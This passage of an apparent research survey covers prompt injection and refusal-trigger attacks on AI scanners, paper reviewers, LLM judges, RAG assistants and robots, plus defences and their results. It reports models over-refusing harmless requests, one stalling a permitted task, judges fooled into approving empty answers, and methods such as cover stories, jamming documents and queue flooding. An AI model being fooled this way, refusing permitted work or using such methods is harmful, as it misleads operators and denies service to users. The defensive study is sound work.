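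In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertising review. The page is evidence of a determined attempt, but the researchers know of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advertising checker. They rate this type of attack as high severity based on what the attacker wants to achieve, not on what happened.

Similar text is also appearing on other websites. The same report describes a page that urges AI systems to recommend a fake betting site. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers separate reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint on real web pages that contain instructions for AI agents.

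### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Academic journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. Some of those reviewers use a language model to help write the review, and some authors have tried to exploit this. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Some were simple requests for a positive review, while others set out a detailed evaluation framework.

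The true number may be higher, because authors could include such text during review and delete it before publication. A search on 7 July 2025 found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Reviewers who break a ban have a reason to hide that they used a model, and the editor may then mistake the model's opinion for a person's.

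*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a first test of one of these instructions, in which researchers added it to two papers and asked GPT-4o to review each one five times. GPT-4o ignored the request to leave out negative points. Its ratings were high, but they had also been high before the instruction was added, with averages of 8.3 and 8, so the test couldn't show that the instruction had helped.

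Later experiments did find an effect. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) compared a fixed hidden instruction with one that an attacker improved by repeatedly testing it on a stand-in AI reviewer. Both raised scores, but the improved one did so more reliably. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions led several AI review systems to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses.

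Thornton suggests that AI paper reviewers are easier to sway than AI code reviewers because a paper's quality is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a program either contains a vulnerability or doesn't. This is plausible and fits Melo and colleagues' finding that reviewers catch false claims more often when they can check them. But having a definite right answer doesn't fully protect code reviewers, since refined arguments got real vulnerabilities past Claude Code and CodeRabbit.

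Authors can also raise AI review scores with changes that no filter for hidden text would find. The survey cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. It's hard to call this an attack, because authors are supposed to write clearly, but it suggests that the scores depend on presentation as well as research.

### Models that grade other models

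Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge might compare chatbots or decide whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. In some kinds of training, each approval counts as a reward, and the model being trained learns to produce more answers like the approved one.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested "master keys", near-empty responses that some LLM judges mark as correct. These responses contain no order and no explanation, so they are neither override text nor a cover story. A model in training could produce one by accident and learn to repeat it, without a human attacker. The paper also presents Master-RM, a family of judge models that resist these responses.

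The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related weakness in which the judge solves the problem itself instead of evaluating the answer it received. Larger models do this more often, which can make them worse judges in this respect. The survey also covers JudgeDeceiver, the first attack to write injected text for a judge using automated optimisation. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) continues this work with tokens that flip a judge's yes-or-no decisions.

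### How the settings compare

The table lists who can influence the model in each setting, who could notice a mistake, and the strongest evidence that the attack works.

| Setting | Who supplies the text | What the model decides | Who sees the original | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email summaries | The sender | What the reader learns from the summary | The recipient, except for the hidden text | A demonstration on Gemini in July 2025, without a success rate (Figueroa) |
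| Email triage | The sender | Whether an email looks like phishing | The recipient, if the email gets through, except for the hidden text | A real phishing campaign, with no confirmed bypass (Red Hot Cyber) |
| Code review | The contributor | Whether to approve a change | The project's maintainers, if they also review it | Approval of 32 of 33 reintroduced vulnerabilities in private copies of real projects (Alexopoulos and colleagues) |
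| Advertising review | The advertiser | Whether an advertisement can run | People who visit the page, except for the hidden text | A scam page with 24 attempts, with no confirmed success (Unit 42) |
| Peer review | The paper's authors | The rating and the list of weaknesses | Human reviewers and editors, except for the hidden text | Higher ratings in controlled studies (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*) |
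| Grading of model answers | Usually another model | Whether an answer is correct or which answer is better | Often nobody, in automated training | Near-empty answers that judges marked correct (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) |

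## What goes wrong when one model has the final say?

When one model has the final say, an attacker who misleads it or keeps it from answering defeats the whole pipeline. An operator can hold every item the model fails to answer, but attackers can then flood the queue and make legitimate users wait. Researchers have used related attacks to block harmless chatbot requests, keep search assistants from answering and halt simulated robots.

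### Why a single decision favours the attacker

The attacker writes most of what the scanner reads and may be able to test it in advance. Many scanners run on models that anyone can use for a small fee, so an attacker can send a draft to the same model and revise it based on the answer. The scanner's operator never sees the failed versions.

The attacker also needs only one success. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious files and an attacker uploads 20 versions of the same malware. If the scanner's mistakes were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one version gets through. Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the attacker can easily keep making new ones.

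If several marketplaces use the same model with the same prompt, a malicious file that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. If their scanners differ, the attacker may have to find a separate way past each one.

The argument is weaker if the model only advises, or if the attacker can't test files against the scanner's model, prompt and surrounding software.

| Attacker's advantage | If the model only advises | If the attacker can't test the configuration |
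|---|---|---|
| Writes the input | Remains | Remains |
| Can test in advance | Remains for the model, but not for the other checks | Disappears, unless a similar model is a good substitute |
| Needs one success | Disappears if another check examines what the model approves | Remains, but the operator can see the failed attempts |
| Can reuse a success | Remains only where the other checks also fail | Remains wherever the configuration is the same |

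Using the model's verdict only as advice helps most, because fooling the model is then not enough to get a malicious file approved. But this works only if a person or another tool also examines the files that the model labels benign. Keeping the scanner's workings secret helps less, because attackers can test it by uploading files to a marketplace that displays its verdicts.

### An invented marketplace

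A hypothetical marketplace receives 10,000 packages a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones, so it misses two a day on average.

Now suppose five of the 20 contain a refusal trigger that always works, and the marketplace publishes whatever the scanner refuses to judge. All five get through. The scanner still misses 10% of the other 15, or 1.5 on average, so the expected total rises from 2 to 6.5, even though the scanner is no worse at recognising malware. Even a trigger that worked half the time would raise the total to 4.25.

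The marketplace could hold refused packages for human review instead. But if the scanner also refuses 2% of the 9,980 benign packages, about 200 of them join the five malicious ones in the queue each day. If each review takes five minutes, three reviewers working eight hours each can check 288 packages a day, more than the roughly 205 in the queue. If they recognise all five malicious packages, the marketplace publishes 1.5 malicious packages a day, fewer than before the attackers started using triggers.

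Then an attacker uploads 2,000 junk files that trigger refusals. The files don't need to contain malware or even work as software.

| Situation | Malicious packages published | Benign packages held | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal triggers or refusals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Five triggers, refusals pass | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Five triggers, refusals held | 1.5 | About 200 | About 205 |
| The same, plus 2,000 junk files | 1.5 | About 200 | About 2,205 |

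The reviewers can still check only 288 packages a day. If they choose at random, they will reach about 26 of the 200 benign packages on the first day. The rest wait, and the backlog grows by more than 1,900 packages each day that the attacker repeats the upload. The marketplace would need about 23 reviewers to keep up.

Failing closed has kept the malware out, but it also lets the attacker deny service to legitimate users. The marketplace could clear the queue by automatically rejecting refused packages, but it would then turn away about 200 legitimate packages a day. If it published the backlog unchecked instead, the five malicious packages would go out too, so an attacker could get malware published by first submitting a flood of junk.

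An attacker might also plant a refusal trigger in someone else's package, for example by contributing a test file to an open-source project. The marketplace would then hold the honest project's next release.

### Blocking harmless requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) is an early demonstration that attackers can make a safety filter block other people's harmless requests. When the study was first posted in October 2024, most research on attacking such filters dealt with getting harmful requests past them.

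In the main scenario, a person uses a language model through an app that adds each question to a stored template. The attacker adds a short string to the template, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the app or tricking the user into installing a doctored version. The string then makes the filter reject every request.

The researchers used an automated search to find short strings that didn't look obviously harmful but caused rejections. They tested the strings on harmless general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading exercises. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model rejected. Llama Guard is an open safety filter built on Meta's Llama models.

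| Model | What the attacker could see | String at the end of the request | String at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | The model's parameters | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | The model's parameters | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% | 15.5% |
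| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit, especially when the string's position varied. Zhang, Xiong and Mao think developers had given this kind of error too little attention. They attribute GPT-4o's resistance to its reasoning but didn't test this, and GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering.

The attack worked best on short requests. The researchers tested requests of 100 to 3,000 characters. A suspect file can be thousands of times longer, so the reported success rates may not apply to a malware scanner.

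Another attack corrupts the model itself. After training on 20 doctored examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking phrase chosen by the attacker, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. This attack requires access to the model's training data, which someone who only uploads packages doesn't have.

Changing a user's template also requires unusual access, and an attacker who can alter files on someone's computer could do worse. A scanner is easier for an attacker to reach because it is meant to read the attacker's text.

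Later studies found ways to block harmless work without changing a template. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guardrails that approve or block each action an AI agent proposes. They prolonged the guardrail's safety analysis by planting text in content that the agent would read.

On a guardrail that used Claude 3.5 Haiku, the decoy problems from OverThink and the inputs from ReasoningBomb lengthened the reasoning by only 15% and 20%, probably because the guardrail inspected the unrelated problems without trying to solve them. The new text made the reasoning nearly 28 times as long.

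The researchers also tested both failure rules with an agent that shopped on a website. The guardrail had 30 seconds to check each action. When a timeout allowed the action, the agent entered payment details and placed an order even though ten of the guardrail's checks had timed out. When a timeout blocked the action, the rule blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The agent then completed three of ten tasks, compared with five when there was no attack, though that difference could be due to chance.

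The attack also slowed agents that had never read the planted text. When several agents shared one guardrail, the affected agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The others waited about two minutes, and the system completed 23.3% less work.

### Jamming a search assistant

Many AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. Outsiders can often add or edit these documents. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one added document can keep the model from answering, which they call jamming. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

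The researchers' "blocker" document is meant to keep the model from answering one question. They wanted the model to reply instead that it lacked information, or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. The assistant retrieves five documents, so the model usually still has four genuine ones. The researchers improved the blocker by repeatedly asking the question and observing the answer, without knowing which model the assistant used.

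The tests covered six small and medium-sized open models, with questions from two large document collections. The blockers stopped the assistant from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents worked up to 90% of the time, but only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

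Each blocker appeared in the results for its own question more than 97% of the time and never in the results for the other test questions. An operator would therefore see a few missing answers rather than a general outage. Users might not suspect an attack either, because models often say they lack information.

Retrieving more genuine documents gave some protection. On the model Vicuna-7b, the blocker documents stopped 72% of answers when the assistant retrieved three documents and 26% when it retrieved ten. On Llama-2-7b, the rate fell only from 60% to 51%. A malware scanner has much less genuine evidence to draw on than this assistant did.

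Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. That would make sense, because some of the blockers exploit a model's reluctance to give unsafe answers. But the evidence is weak, because the clearest comparison covers only three models and other safety benchmarks didn't show the same pattern.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) used refusal triggers for the same purpose. Their attacker can add documents but can't query the language model. In the simplest version, where the attacker also knows nothing about the retrieval software, GPT-4 still refused 79% of previously answerable HotpotQA questions and about 25% from each of two other collections.

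The type of question may explain the difference. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the system failed to answer 43% of them even without an attack. A model with incomplete evidence may be easier to divert. If the attacker does know the retrieval software, one document can also block answers to several similar questions.

An operator can notice when refusals increase. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, therefore developed documents that make a model give fluent but useless answers. The model discusses the topic, mentions invented disagreements between sources and never commits to a conclusion. The attack produced such answers more than 79% of the time and open refusals less than 15% of the time.

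A scanner that must return a label can't ramble like this, but it can return "unknown" or "suspicious". A pipeline that checks only for missing verdicts would treat either label as a normal result.

Retrieved text can cause refusals even without this kind of refinement. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a benchmark for harmless questions that models refuse when the retrieved documents contain harmful material. Its test cases vary the user's intent and the documents' content separately.

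### Robots that stop for false alarms

A robot fails closed by stopping. This usually makes sense when someone shouts a warning, but it also lets anyone who can imitate a warning stop the robot. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied false alarms that an attacker might play through a hidden speaker. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, which a language model reads along with a camera image and the robot's current task.

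The researchers simulated a household robot controlled by one of four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B or Qwen3-VL-32B. They tested 15 short alerts. Some told the robot to stop, and others reported a hazard. When the system prompt treated sound as trustworthy, the five most effective alerts stopped the robot in an average of 68% of trials across the four models.

They then tried six more cautious prompts. Telling the model to act only on several alerts within five seconds reduced the average to 9%, and telling it to treat all sound as unreliable reduced the average to 12%.

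But the prompt that told the models to distrust sound helped them resist false alarms by making them ignore most alarms, including real ones. All four responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

Some models also ignored an order to stop but still failed to continue their work. With the same prompt, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the alert and did not continue its task. Qwen often did this without a false alarm too, so Steinberg and Gal subtract these ordinary interruptions and attribute 31.5 percentage points to the attack.

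They conclude that none of the prompts reliably suppressed false alarms while preserving the response to real hazards. A false alarm can use the same words as a real one, so a model can't tell them apart without other evidence. The camera sometimes helped. Across all the tests, a false report of an overheating motor, which a camera can't check, stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for a false report of a spill on the floor.

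Two different alerts usually worked better than one. GPT-5 Nano stopped in 65% of trials after one alert and in 97% after two different ones. Qwen stopped in 70% after one alert and 90% after two different ones, but in only 46% when the robot heard the same alert twice. The models' written reasoning suggests that they treated different alerts as independent signs of danger, even though one attacker had supplied both. A malware scanner could make the same mistake if a file's comments, metadata and documentation all supported the same cover story.

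Safety training doesn't seem to be the main cause. A version of Qwen with the effects of that training removed stopped in 14.5% of trials, about as often as the original, which stopped in 13.8%. At least in Qwen, the problem seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

The experiment used simulated robots and tested only changes to the prompt, so the trade-off it found might not hold with better evidence. A motor temperature sensor or software that verifies a speaker's voice, for example, might distinguish real alarms from false ones. Steinberg and Gal recommend such measures but didn't test them.

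### Does the attacker need the same model?

Keeping the scanner's model secret could help an operator a lot if attacks prepared on one model failed on every other. The studies above differ widely on whether attacks transfer between models.

| Study | Where the researchers prepared the text | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | Six small or medium-sized open models | Jammed 0–13% of questions on eight larger or proprietary models |
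| Zhang, Xiong and Mao | Llama Guard 3 | Blocked 65.8% of harmless requests on Llama Guard 2, but 0.7% on GPT-4o |
| Suo and colleagues | Without querying the target model | Jammed about 25–79% of questions on GPT-4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | One open guardrail model | Made the reasoning of seven other models 13–63 times as long |

In the first two studies, an automated search adjusted the text until it worked on a particular model. Such text often exploits quirks that other models don't share. The two studies with better results used readable text that exploits behaviors common to many models, such as refusing dangerous requests or following a safety checklist. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the studies also used different models and measured different outcomes.

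Attacks written in simple text can work without any preparation on a model. In the robot study, one order to stop succeeded in more than 33% of trials on each of the four models. Keeping a scanner's configuration secret may therefore protect it well against finely tuned strings but poorly against ordinary language.

The malicious file in JFrog's test stopped some products but not others, so an attacker who knows only that a marketplace uses some language model can't be sure the same text will work there.

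### Can't attackers evade every scanner?

Attackers can also evade conventional antivirus software by buying a product, testing malware on it in private and reusing whatever gets through. Windows Defender also missed some of the altered programs in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

This is a good reason not to single out language models as unreliable, but it doesn't justify giving one the final say. VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus engines because each of them misses some malware. If every scanner can fail, relying on a single scanner of any kind is a problem.

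Language models also have weaknesses that antivirus engines mostly don't. An attacker can get a model to approve malicious content by including a plausible, innocent explanation for it, which an antivirus engine wouldn't take into account.

An LLM scanner can also refuse to scan a file because the file discusses a subject such as weapons. An antivirus engine can crash or run out of time, but it doesn't refuse files because of their subject. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training can also teach models to associate harmless cues with refusal. A file might then cause a refusal without containing anything dangerous, and an operator couldn't block every such cue in advance. Even without an attacker, these mistaken refusals can deny service to legitimate users, which Campbell and colleagues call "safety-induced denial-of-service."

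Mistakes are also harder to correct. An antivirus company can add a pattern for newly discovered malware without changing how its engine treats most other files. The operator of an LLM scanner often rents the model and can change only the prompt and the surrounding software. Adding an instruction to the prompt can affect many unrelated decisions, as it did when the robots stopped responding to real hazards. The provider can retrain the model or adjust its guardrails, but the operator may not control when the provider does this or what else changes.

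Scanners from different companies may also run on the same model. The same embedded text could then mislead two scanners, even if a marketplace bought both to get independent opinions.

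## Can the content be cleaned or the model hardened?

Both are possible, and both help to some extent. Software can strip comments from source code before a model reads it, and developers can train a model to ignore most embedded commands. A believable false explanation is much harder to defend against. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to distrust whatever a file claimed about itself, the model still labelled 15 of 35 malicious programs benign.

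### Removing comments and renaming variables

Comments in source code don't affect what a program does, so an operator can delete them all and still give the model every line that runs. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the report on its tests with 100 Workers, recommends this as a simple and highly effective step.

Removing comments would have worked on several of the real attacks, because FRUITSHELL, the Hades packages and GuardBreaker all carried their messages in comments. Without its comment, the GuardBreaker script would have contained no request about nuclear weapons for a model or guardrail to refuse.

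Cloudflare doesn't report testing comment removal. The best evidence comes from code review, where AI reviewers rejected all 28 persuasive changes once Alexopoulos and colleagues had removed the comments, descriptions and commit messages. The researchers removed all three together, so the result doesn't show how much the comments mattered.

Cloudflare's measurements suggest that deleting comments would help some models more than others. Added comments made one model much worse at catching malicious scripts, so deleting them should undo the loss. But 1,000 comments made another model more suspicious, so deleting them would remove a useful warning sign. An operator could preserve that sign by having ordinary software count the comments addressed to AI tools before deleting them.

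Cloudflare also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, so that a reassuring name can't sway the model. It doesn't report a test of this either. Renaming also removes accurate names, which help a model follow what a program does. The renaming software has to leave the names of operating system functions unchanged, because they show what the program can do to the computer.

This kind of cleaning can miss text that isn't in a comment. The npm package that Koi examined kept its message in an unused string. A more thorough tool could remove unused strings too, but an attacker can easily give a string some minor use.

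Compiled programs are harder to clean. Compilation removes source comments but leaves the file names, web addresses and error messages that a program needs when it runs. The operator only has to clean the copy that the model reads, but deleting every string from that copy would remove important evidence, such as the address to which a program sends stolen passwords. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a scanner that left out self-justifying strings might have resisted their cover story better, but they didn't test one.

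An email scanner has to judge the message's wording. Software could give the model only the words the recipient would see, which would have removed the hidden instruction in Figueroa's attack on Gemini, but a visible phishing message would remain. Agent skills pose a similar problem because they rely on plain-language instructions to work.

Removing comments also doesn't help when malicious code is buried in megabytes of library code. For scripts that are too long, Cloudflare suggests keeping the functional code and cutting boilerplate, metadata and known libraries first. The software would have to compare each library with its official release, for example by hash, because an attacker could hide malicious code in an altered copy.

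### Marking content as untrusted

Operators can label untrusted text that they can't remove. In a technique called spotlighting, they use software to put special markers around the text or re-encode it, and they instruct the model in the prompt not to obey anything marked this way.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues formally that marking cannot be enough by itself. The argument assumes that the marking is injective, meaning two different texts never look the same after marking, so anyone who knows the method can undo it. For any model that obeys a command in unmarked text, there is therefore a possible model that reacts to the marked version exactly the same way. Marking protects the system only if the model respects the marks, and only experiments can show whether a real model does.

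*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that spotlighting gave no real protection on two open models. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while its tools return text that contains planted commands. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, the attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time with spotlighting and 39.5% without it. On NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, the rates were 11.4% with spotlighting and 11.7% without it.

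Repeating the user's task after the untrusted text worked somewhat better, reducing the attack success rate to 34.1% on Gemma and 6.3% on Nemotron. But it also cut Gemma's score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use from 57% to 33%, even when there was no attack.

Those tests measured whether an agent carried out a planted command. A scanner returns a verdict, which is closer to grading. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested seven models on grading tasks. In one task, the model compared an answer to a maths problem with the correct solution and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The attacker submitted text that contained no solution and tried to get it marked correct.

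Gros and Gleave tested whether the position of the untrusted text mattered. Many AI services distinguish between the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool results. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool results no authority, so a tool result seems a safe place for an untrusted answer. The researchers compared putting the answer in a fake tool result with putting it in the user's message. They also tried adding a warning that the answer might be an attempt to manipulate the verdict.

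Three other models wrote the attacks and revised them over seven rounds, separately for each layout, so each defence faced attacks designed to beat it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on new maths problems.

| Model | User's message | User's message, with warning | Pretend tool result | Pretend tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
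| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

Without a warning, the simulated tool result made every model easier to fool, though the increase was not statistically clear for GPT-5.4. Across this task and two others, tool results did worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and better in one, with no clear difference in the other 30.

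Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to trust tools because search results and program output are usually accurate. Many of the successful attacks claimed that an earlier check had confirmed the answer, and such a claim may sound more believable when it seems to come from a tool. This is worrying for scanners that open files themselves, as ClawHub's judge can, because they may receive the attacker's text as a tool result. Gros and Gleave note that a realistic file-reading tool might give different results from their simulated one.

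The warning had a large effect on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in the user's message, but it often had little effect. Across all three tasks, it clearly helped in seven of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in three. More reasoning may be a better defence. When the researchers replayed their attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate for the pretend tool result fell from 97% to 27%. But they had tuned those attacks against the model's default setting, so an attacker who tuned them against medium reasoning might do better.

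Marking helps even less against a cover story. *PARSE* (2026) reports that spotlighting gives the model no useful signal when planted text imitates a document's ordinary content. Marks identify text that came from outside, but in a malware scan nearly all the evidence comes from the same untrusted file, so the marks don't help the model tell a false description from a true one.

### Detecting injected text

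Some operators put a detector in front of the model to look for injected text and stop the scan if it finds any. The simplest kind searches for fixed patterns. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) compared pattern matching with a trained classifier.

One study examined an AI agent that analyzes compiled programs with Ghidra, a tool that turns them back into readable code. Each attack hid text inside a program. The text imitated a finished exchange between the agent and its tools and included a different program's code, so that the agent would describe that program instead of the real one. All 20 test attacks deceived Qwen3-8B, and 13 of them deceived the larger OSS-120B.

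The pattern matcher looked for the punctuation around the fake conversation markers. When the researchers changed that punctuation slightly, the matcher missed all 20 files. The change also weakened the attack, which then deceived Qwen3-8B eight times and OSS-120B ten times. So the filter had some value even after the attacker evaded it, though less for the larger model.

To build the classifier, Crawford and McClure collected text from 100 harmless programs and 40 that contained attacks. They passed each text through a small language model and trained a neural network to recognise attacks from the model's internal representations. They used 70% of the texts for training and 15% to choose a design, and kept the rest for the final test.

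| Method | Share of malicious texts found | Share of alarms that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 60% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 83.3% | 97.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 texts, only five of them malicious. If that is right, the classifier found all five and raised one false alarm, while the pattern matcher found three and raised no false alarms. Finding two more malicious texts is weak evidence that the classifier is better.

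The classifier also flagged all 20 test attacks, with both the original and the altered punctuation, when it read a list of each program's strings. In the decompiled code, it flagged only 15 of 24 functions that contained the original attacks and 17 of 24 that contained the altered ones.

Crawford and McClure then tuned the attacks to evade the classifier, using an automated search that rewarded text for both deceiving Qwen3-8B and looking harmless to the classifier. With decompiled code as the classifier's input, the search found a successful attack for 13 of the 20 programs. The published figures for string lists conflict: the description of the method says the search found nothing that the classifier labeled harmless, but the results list success on all 20 programs.

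The researchers also found a way to store the text so that it appeared in the decompiled code but not in the string list. A classifier that read only the string list never received the text, and 18 of the 20 attacks worked. An operator therefore has to run the detector on everything the model will read, in the same form.

The search used probability scores from both the classifier and the target model. Someone who uploads a package to a marketplace normally sees neither, so they probably couldn't match the search's 13 successes out of 20. But the detector's task was also easier than it would be in a real scanner, because the programs were short teaching examples and the attacks all imitated a conversation in a distinctive way. A cover story written like product documentation would contain much less for a detector to find.

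### False alarms

A detector can also block harmless content because it resembles an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 other harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. It then retested those 113 with the words removed. The table shows the share of prompts each detector rejected.

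| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with attack-like words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the jump in rejection rates between the first two columns to the attack-like words, but the last column supports this only for some detectors. Removing the words from the 113 prompts cut ProtectAI's rejection rate by 30 percentage points but Lakera Guard's by only 11, although Lakera Guard's rates on the two sets of prompts differed by 49 points. Something else about those prompts must have caused most of Lakera Guard's false alarms.

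Either way, the error rates are high for a marketplace. The invented marketplace in the previous section received 9,980 harmless packages a day. If Prompt Guard 2 rejected 7.4% of them, as it did with ordinary prompts, about 740 packages would need human review, but the three reviewers could check only 288. Security tools and software for testing language models would be among the packages most likely to be rejected, because they discuss attacks for good reasons.

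Guard models have also learned shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant wording changed several models' safety judgements.

False alarms matter less if an operator treats the detector's alarm only as evidence, passing it to the scanning model or a reviewer instead of rejecting the package. This would also build on Fetterman's and Koi's observations that, in real malware, a message addressed to an AI scanner was itself a reason for suspicion.

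### Training the model to ignore commands

Developers can also train the scanning model itself. Dhouib and colleagues' method, RAISED, first records the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token as it completes tasks without any attack. A second copy of the model then trains on the same tasks, sometimes with injected commands added. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second copy's probabilities are from the recorded ones, so the model learns to continue as if the injected text were not there.

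The training reduced the success rate of the AgentDojo attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% on Gemma and from 11.7% to 0.5% on Nemotron. Without an attack, Gemma completed almost as many of its tasks as before, 83.5% compared with 84.5%.

An earlier method, SecAlign++, made Gemma about as resistant but reduced its task completion to 77.3%. Some failures came from too much suspicion. One task required changing a password using a code from the user's inbox. The original model found the code and changed the password, but a model trained with an earlier defence stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the task alone.

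RAISED's goal suits a scanner, because a file should get the same verdict whether or not it contains a message to the scanner. But its results cover commands that told an agent to take some action. The researchers also took the test attacks from existing benchmarks and didn't adapt them to the trained model. Such adaptation can matter a lot, since Crawford and McClure's classifier did much worse once the search could tune attacks against it.

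Training a scanner to resist cover stories would need different examples. A file with a false description would have to get the same verdict it would get without one, but a true description should sometimes change the verdict, as it should have for the Hopper component that Code Insight called malicious. A model that learned to ignore all descriptions would lose the information in the true ones.

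Hardening a model can also make it refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues gave models two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt. In one test, an undefended Llama 3 refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4%. After training with StruQ, another defence against injected commands, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%.

The defence's developers may have intended part of this, since an extra request after the main one is a common form of injection. But if an operator put several files in one prompt to save money, the scanner might return a verdict on the first file and refuse the rest, and a fail-open pipeline would then publish them.

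Many operators can't use these methods. An operator can retrain an open model such as Gemma, but one who rents a model from a provider usually depends on the provider's training.

### Telling the model to distrust claims

Any operator can change the prompt. Choi and colleagues tested a prompt that described a file's strings, section names and metadata as attacker-controlled, and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat a file's statements about itself as claims to verify. The prompt didn't mention cover stories, so the researchers had not tailored it to their own attack. They ran the ordinary prompt and the new one at the same time, on the same version of the model and the same 35 Windows programs.

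| Verdict on malicious programs with a cover story | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that advised distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scanner labelled 14 programs benign with the ordinary prompt but not with the new one, and no program changed in the other direction. With the new prompt, a marketplace that held every file not labelled benign would have stopped 20 of the 35 programs instead of six.

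With the new prompt, the model still judged 15 malicious programs, or 43%, to be benign. The attacker also didn't adapt to that prompt. Someone who knew about it could revise the story to explain whatever the model might flag as suspicious, much as the attackers in the code review experiments revised their arguments after each objection.

The test included no harmless programs, so it can't show how often the extra distrust would make a scanner reject them. A prompt that advised distrust made Steinberg and Gal's robots ignore real alarms as well as false ones. A scanner given such a prompt could make the opposite mistake and reject genuine security products. Choi and colleagues consider "suspicious" a safe verdict for uncertain cases, which is reasonable if someone then examines the file. A marketplace that automatically blocked such files would need to know how many of them were harmless.

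The prompt also required Gemini to verify claims but included little information to check them against. Gemini could compare the details extracted from the file with each other and with information it already had about the product, but it had no independent record of who made the file.

### Checking claims outside the model

Choi and colleagues propose provenance checks, in which ordinary software tests a file's claims before the model reads them. For Windows programs, the most useful check is verifying the digital signature. A publisher can sign a program with a private key, and anyone can then use the matching certificate to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, which they can't confirm from a string in the file that names a company.

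The software would compare the company named in the file with the one on the certificate. It could also compare the file's name, size and version with a database of real products. For Linux programs, it could check package records and build identifiers. The model would then receive a separate field marking each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted.

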